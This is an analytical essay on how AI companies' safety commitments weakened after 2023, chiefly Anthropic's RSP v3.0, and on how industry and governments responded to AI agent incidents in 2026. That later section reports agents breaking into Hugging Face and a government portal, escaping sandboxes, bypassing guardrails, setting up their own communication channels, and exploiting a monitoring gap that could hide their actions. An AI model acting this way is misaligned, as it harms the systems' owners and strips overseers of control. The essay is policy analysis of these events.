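*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, compares the old and new policies. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

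The new promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to holding back such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, provided that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make that argument. No promise of delay covers a close race against careless rivals, where restraint hurts a company most and models of AI races predict the most danger.

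In security, for example, Anthropic had been expected to protect its most capable future models from theft by foreign governments. It now recommends that standard to the industry, but firmly promises only to keep the Level 3 protections it already has.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and any riskier ones it uses only internally, and explain why the company chose to go ahead. Williams and Freund said no other leading AI company did this in a structured way. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model above the high threshold and its public version omits important information, so for now Anthropic mostly reviews its own work. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding, and by April it had met two of them.

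Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic described the revisions in its changelog as mostly clarifications, and a promise to consider pausing doesn't require the company to pause, though some readers may see the addition as a partial return to the old promise.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the charge of broken promises

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards for later levels were beyond what any single company could implement.

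Biology is an example of the first reason. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. On the third reason, the research organisation RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

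In the policy itself, Anthropic gives more weight to competition. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it weakened the promise; it acted on what it expected its rivals to do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it on different grounds. He helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and is married to the company's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that the old policy distorted people's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop for years, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that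 it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he did not want them working under that pressure. He says that neither new dangers nor new political setbacks prompted the change.

He thinks that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required work from teams with many other priorities. The later levels didn't have this effect because nobody knew how to reach them. Staff could either pursue unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline was far off.

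Karnofsky describes a real problem. The Navy faced a similar one with SUBSAFE, but it kept the serious consequence and relied on independent inspectors. Anthropic removed most of the consequence and left the decision with its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy, though the Trust and the board must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Version 3.2 of the policy moved slightly toward the Navy's approach by giving the Trust a say over outside reviewers.

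Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of abandoning many earlier commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. He also asks how much Anthropic had benefited from people relying on those promises. Other critics say employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding on the company. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in it, and asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said in advance that the policy was empty.

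Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he writes that Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't share them. That description fits version 2.0 much better than the original, which had only the emergency exception and the footnote about other companies' models. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic followed its own procedure for amendments, but people who took the promise literally have good reason to feel misled.

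That doesn't settle whether the new policy is worse. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but warmed to it, because they thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave a promise in place that it would not honour. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of careless rivals, the company should campaign harder for it.

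### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to release a model only if safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium" or below. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the danger had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

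This is narrower than the exception Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, because only an actual release triggers it. But the third condition is hard to apply. If several dangerous systems are already available, each new one adds only a little to the total danger, and every company can say this about its own system. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped formally tracking mass persuasion as a danger and added several new dangers to study, including models that hide their abilities from testers.

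Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking a promise made at an international summit. In September 2025 it widened the framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

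Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no safety frameworks in 2023, so even a weak one would add to their commitments. Both published their first in February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul the year before. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. It published a report and a final framework in August. The framework set a low bar in one of its tests for loss of control, which required a model to lie less than half the time on a set of questions about honesty.

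Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic, bringing the total to 12. The weakening happened mainly among the early adopters, while latecomers were making modest promises for the first time. Someone who followed only Anthropic would see a decline but miss the spread of frameworks to other companies.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has asked panels of outside experts to grade AI companies since 2024. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and from a questionnaire, which companies can decline to answer. The experts then grade each company under six headings: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for preventing an existential catastrophe, governance, and the sharing of information. The first three editions gave these overall grades to the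 American companies and Google DeepMind:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No grade in the table fell. But the institute changed its method between editions, from 42 indicators in the first to 33 in the second and 35 in the third. The expert panel also judged the evidence without a fixed formula. The Chinese company Zhipu went from a D to an F and back to a D within a year, which suggests that part of the movement in grades comes from the method and the panel. A company can also raise its grade by disclosing more about what it already does.

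In July 2026 the institute reported that companies had weakened their safety commitments. This is consistent with the rising grades in earlier editions, because safety frameworks are only one of the six headings. A company can weaken its framework and still improve its overall grade through better testing or fuller answers. The grades were also low throughout. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

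### The people who left

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in the spring, told *Fortune* that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

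In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team he advised, which had studied whether OpenAI and the world were ready for human-level AI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, which had worked on the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. The same month Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril.

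Hirschman's account of exit fits OpenAI fairly well. The company lost many of the people most likely to object, and within a year it had loosened its framework. But nobody has shown that those who left would have stopped the change, and OpenAI kept hiring safety researchers. Some of those who left continued similar work at Anthropic, including Leike, who went within weeks to lead it, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who joined that summer. These moves helped create the concentration of talent at Anthropic that *Have we already lost?* complains about.

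The departures also led to some repairs. In May 2024 reporters learned that OpenAI had made departing employees give up their right to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. After an outcry, OpenAI released them from the agreements. In 2025 California gave legal protection to employees of AI companies who report serious dangers, and Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop people raising safety concerns. Hirschman said in his later work that exit could strengthen voice, and in this case the departures made it easier for employees to speak out.

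### Governments

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. He didn't need Congress to do so, because Congress had never made the order law. Companies could still test their models, but the government lost its main legal basis for demanding the results.

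State laws have been harder to remove. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state regulation of AI. In December Trump signed an order to set up a team of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Just over a week later, the governor of New York signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

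SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and New York's final law is similar. Williams and Freund trace such laws to companies' voluntary frameworks, as does Anthropic. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer legally abandon its framework, but it can still weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its RSP less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it meets its legal duties through a separate document. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in 2026.

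The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The final version of this change took effect in July 2026 and moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. The EU did not postpone its separate rules for the most capable general models, which deal more directly with catastrophic risk and began to apply in August 2025.

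International summits drifted further from safety. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. France held an AI "Action" Summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and India held an AI "Impact" Summit a year later. Both gave more attention than the earlier summits to investment and access to AI. The international scientific report on AI safety commissioned at Bletchley has continued despite this shift, and its second full edition came out in February 2026.

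### Stronger protection in use

The government bodies that test AI models kept working too, though under new names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It began as a small task force in 2023 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, but a month later the White House gave the institute a role in testing models for national security risks.

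The British institute also has some of the best evidence that safeguards improved. In December 2025 it compared how long its experts took to find a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, but they still succeeded with every system they tested. Seven hours of work will not stop a determined expert, but it would discourage many others and give the company more chance to notice the attempt.

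Anthropic says its policy led it to build the filters behind protections of this kind. OpenAI added similar protections in July 2025, when it began to treat some of its models as highly capable in biology. These measures slow a product down and sometimes block legitimate users. Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 left Anthropic's existing protections in place and weakened only its promise of stronger ones later.

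Better safeguards don't show that the safety shortfall shrank, because the models also became more dangerous. Because Anthropic had trouble with its biology tests, even the company can't say exactly how much more dangerous they became.

### Did one retreat cause the next?

The timing suggests that much of the retreat in early 2025 had a shared cause. Between 20 January and 15 April, the United States revoked its executive order on AI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied their safeguards more closely to those of their rivals, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the Paris summit turned towards investment. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so he did not need any company's example. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, which made American developers feel less secure.

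On 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in a speech in Paris, and the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The timing is weak evidence that the speech caused the withdrawal, because the Commission had prepared the programme that included it before Vance spoke, and gave the lack of agreement among lawmakers as its reason.

Anthropic adopted an exception for competition in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. The later companies may have copied the earlier ones, but all three could have taken the idea from METR. It suggested such a clause in 2023, when it introduced the idea of these safety frameworks, to stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Karnofsky says that in February 2025, two months before OpenAI changed its framework, he began pushing for what became version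 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so OpenAI's change probably didn't prompt his effort.

There is better evidence that government inaction weakened Anthropic's promise. The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, so that it would not have to meet the highest standards alone. When they didn't, it cited the political climate as one reason for giving up those standards. If we are tracking all the protection the world has, this counts as self-reinforcing decline and belongs in *a*, because one part of the shortfall caused another. The US government's retreat is outside pressure, and belongs in *u*, if we are tracking only the companies.

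Expectations about competitors also had an effect, even though no rival had yet overtaken Anthropic while it paused. This is a weaker form of the ratchet in the racing model, in which each company reduces its precautions because it expects the others to, and that expectation can be wrong. If this is the main cause of the decline, credible evidence that a rival is being careful would help reverse it, which is presumably why Anthropic offers to match careful competitors.

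The reaction to version 3.0 is one sign that an earlier loosening can make a later one easier to accept. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the lost promise to pause, partly because an exception, which Anthropic had widened in 2024, already made it conditional. They were right about the text, but people compare each change with the version before it and seldom go back to the first. However, Karnofsky describes a long and difficult year of getting the rewrite through, so the change did not simply happen without effort. The loosening also did not speed up, since the next two versions, in April 2026, mostly clarified the policy or gave outsiders slightly more power.

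The evidence therefore points to outside pressure as the main cause, with some carry-over from governments to companies and from one version of a policy to the next. It is too thin to estimate *a*. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to drop their own promises without adding anything in return. If a rival did so and cited Anthropic, that would be much clearer evidence that one decline causes another than anything in the record up to June 2026. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy the new policy, including its reports, because he believes no leading company would have stopped for long on its own.

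## Did the AI incidents of 2026 reverse the decline?

In the second half of 2026, several companies' AI systems got into computers they had no permission to use. These were warning incidents, meaning real failures, short of catastrophe, that show a danger to people who had not accepted it. They tested Rohin Shah's prediction that people would learn from AI's minor failures before a catastrophic one. If Shah was right, the incidents should have led to lasting repairs. Pessimists would expect a short pause, a patch for whatever had visibly broken, and then a return to earlier practices.

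### What the agents did

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability internally and had not released the model behind them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

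More disclosures followed. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of September's news, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had got out of closed test environments. Some had reached live systems. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-statistics portal in June. On 20 September, an automatic off switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had interfered with US government websites, the Associated Press (AP) reported.

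OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. These cases include agents that bypassed a guardrail or set up their own communication channels, so the total is not a count of break-ins. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Who responded, and how firmly

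The companies acted within weeks, the White House took until the end of September, and Congress had passed nothing by early December.

| Date | Response | Binding? | State of things in early December | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | No | Ended after two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August | OpenAI |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses its riskier training | No | Ended after several weeks | Anthropic |
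| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a slower pace | No | Outside evaluators at work in Anthropic since October | Anthropic |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training again | No | Ended after 11 days | OpenAI |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No fixed end | OpenAI |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December | Any signatory |
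| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry | Yes, where it issues legal demands | No fixed end | The FTC |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Yes | Signed, not yet in force | New York's legislature, or Congress |

Employees of AI companies also wrote a non-binding open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The two binding entries in the table are weaker evidence of correction than they look. One is an inquiry, which can end without changing anything, and the other is the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed seven months before the Hugging Face breach.

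### What the pauses left behind

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

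Both pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them, but what a company changes before it restarts matters more than how long it stops. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access, and extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It expects staff to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed.

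Those repairs stayed in place after the pauses ended, but they will need defending. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers. A manager who is short of chips and has seen no serious alerts for a year will have an obvious reason to cut it, much as NASA's managers had with safety work when the Shuttle kept landing safely.

Outsiders also found gaps in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The reviewers were METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security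 overhaul* (2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than either pause, since the company had planned to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI's framework allows the company to hold back a dangerous model, so in this case its conduct was consistent with its written rule. OpenAI can still reverse the decision.

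### A dropped promise and a real pause

Anthropic doesn't fit either view well. In February it dropped its general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but that summer it paused some of its work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

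The February decision didn't prevent a later pause, though it should have made one less likely if each loosening makes the next one easier. The episode doesn't show that declines reliably correct themselves either, because the company paused at its own discretion and could end the pause the same way.

A written promise to pause matters when a pause would benefit society but the company would rather carry on. Suppose an unsafe training run would cost the company 10, through lawsuits and damage to its own systems and reputation, and would cost everyone else 90. The company has selfish reasons to pause if pausing costs it less than 10, but for society as a whole a pause is worth having at any cost up to 100. The promise therefore makes a difference when pausing costs between 10 and 100.

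A pause of a few weeks, at about the time that OpenAI was also stopping, probably set Anthropic back so little that it could choose to pause without having promised to. The old policy was meant for a much harder case, in which the company might have to stop for a year while careless rivals overtook it. Anthropic's conduct shows that it takes precautions when they set it back only a little, but nothing that happened in 2026 tested what it would do in the harder case. The best evidence of that is still its February rewrite of the policy.

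Counting promises therefore misses real improvements, such as this pause. Counting pauses can overstate improvement, because a company with poor safeguards has more occasions to stop. A year with no pauses might be better than a year with three.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that the leading companies coordinate on safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies already had good reasons to move at a safe pace.

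Permanent evaluators went from proposal to practice fastest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting employee-level access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to those in public.

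The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson told AP in October that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. Reuters had reported that both companies initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

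This correction is better than a patch because it addresses why earlier checks failed. Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company months before its release, and the danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

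Like the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, the arrangement gives outsiders a close view, but unlike SUBSAFE, it gives them no power to withhold a certificate. Even if METR publishes a damning report on a model, Anthropic can still train and release it. Anthropic also chose METR. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told AP that evaluators whom companies hire or employ are open to undue pressure. The Shuttle's safety office had a similar weakness.

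### The White House Accord

In the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's company and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check safety, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all this. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the accord uses "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. According to AI Central, every leading AI company was already doing most of these things.

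The accord has since gained some dates. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, the task force's members met the accord's signatories. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date too (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

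Deadlines help because they make failure visible. But the accord was still "nonbinding" after the meeting, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that hires no auditor by New Year breaks no law.

The leading companies want a more permanent body. In September, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

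The new authority would set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises a report from The Information, a technology news site. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards themselves. The founders hoped to start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but the launch was still unconfirmed in early December. They didn't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of models that anyone can download. No law requires AI companies to join, whereas FINRA gets its power from a law that requires brokers to join such a body.

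### Licensing without a published rule

AP judged in October that the United States was "further from governing AI systems than it was a few years ago". The record of formal rules supports this. President Biden's executive order was no longer in force, and Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said the voluntary commitments companies had given him were more specific than the accord.

In practice, though, the federal government had more control over new models than it had in 2023. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest ones. OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the administration was approving releases, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement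 a de facto licensing system. The arrangement grew out of a June executive order, and as of mid-October the administration had still not published the framework or said which models it covers.

AP is therefore right about the law but too pessimistic about the government's power. However, outsiders can't check whether officials apply an unpublished framework consistently, and a president can drop it quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order. The framework is also poor evidence that the incidents reversed the decline, since the June order came before the Hugging Face breach.

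The FTC's inquiry at least has legal force. The agency, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is examining how AI companies contain their agents and what they disclose. AI Central reports that the FTC planned to demand documents and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The inquiry started before the end of September, so the accord did not prompt it.

### Bills, votes and the veto

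Legislators moved a long way toward regulating AI but finished little, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original version would also have barred states from adding new duties in those areas. In November Trahan rewrote it so that stricter state laws would survive. She also wanted companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by 4 December.

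Obernolte instead hoped that an AI bill from the summer would pass before Democrats take over the House on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). In its headline, the Russian newspaper calls this an attempt to entrench weak regulation, and Pierson's work on path dependence explains why a party about to lose power might try. The bill would also give the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, so it isn't simply an attempt to block oversight.

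Two stronger proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would make developers get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve. That would be the kind of shared speed limit that Gan's model supports. But most of SAFE, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the time between generations of models is "measured in weeks".

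Acting quickly can also produce bills with gaps. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. It was still in committee in late November.

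The November elections improved the odds of a law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes required to overcome a filibuster, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That looks possible. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

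But Trump can veto the resulting bill, and overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks winning those votes would be hard at the present level of concern, or would require a bill too weak to be useful. He expects narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, to have a better chance.

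Voters were worried. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. This looks like the thermostatic response Wlezien describes, but the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and many of these will last for decades if Freitas-Groff's results carry over. But because the measures regulate buildings, they may affect safety only by making computing power scarcer.

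### Motives and dismissals

Some critics think the companies' alarm was a sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and AP reports that their calls for caution struck some people as an attempt to please investors before the elections. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law could look like "moat digging", meaning that rules written by the leading companies would keep smaller rivals out. AI Central makes the same charge against the accord. The signatories already have the teams and committees it describes, so if Congress turned it into law, only their competitors would have to pay for new ones.

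The charge is plausible for the accord and the standards body, where the companies are helping to write rules that others may have to follow. It is less plausible for the pauses, because a company that wants to impress investors does not usually shelve its next product, although it may do so if it fears a disaster just before selling shares. A measure can also work even if the motive is self-interested. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the ozone layer still benefited. Ferguson's objection also raises a legal problem, since companies that agree on a common pace without an exemption may be breaking competition law.

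The dismissals at OpenAI are more troubling because they could affect whether anyone inside objects next time. In October three researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders cannot judge between them. But colleagues will decide for themselves how risky it is to speak up. As in Granovetter's example, a few people who would have objected alone may matter out of proportion to their number.

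### Whether the warnings worked

Scientists disagreed about what the incidents meant. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish serious incidents. They said that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign. He thought the incidents mainly showed engineering errors and were little evidence of a danger to human existence.

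LeCun and the researchers behind the letter agree more about the cause of the incidents than about the lesson, since the researchers also blamed weak testing and containment. If LeCun is right, better isolation should solve most of the problem. The September escape from OpenAI's systems partly supports his view, because it reached the internet only to a limited extent and the company contained it. But it happened after a month of work on containment, and further tests then found more ways out. MIRI's worry about patches applies here. A stronger sandbox holds until a more capable model finds the next hole, and it does not reduce the model's tendency to look for one.

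President Trump told the United Nations in September that safety warnings were a "hoax", and a few days later he hosted the signing of the accord. Even though he denied the danger, he felt some need to respond to it, but his response was to praise the companies for policing themselves. The reaction abroad has been similarly soft. AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that a British foundation published ten principles for responsible AI on 4 December with the support of King Charles, and that Britain's prime minister hopes for a global agreement at a summit in November 2027.

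The AI companies responded quickly by the standards of the other technologies. Boeing kept the 737 MAX flying after one crash, whereas OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of a breach that caused no reported deaths. Outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic three months after the breach. This is corrective feedback of roughly the kind Shah predicted, and it went further than patching the specific holes the agents had used.

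The incidents of 2026 did not restore what governments and companies had given up earlier. No company is known to have reinstated a binding promise to pause, and the new federal controls depend on one president's decisions. The evidence therefore suggests that the leading companies have partly corrected how they work, but that the decline in the rules that would hold them to it has not yet reversed. It is too early to tell whether even the partial correction will last. The pauses came when safety was in the news every week and several rivals were embarrassed at once. A harder test will come when a competitor is ahead, monitoring has found nothing for months, and an evaluator asks a company to delay a model that it badly wants to sell.

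## Could AI systems that escape correction make later ones harder to correct?

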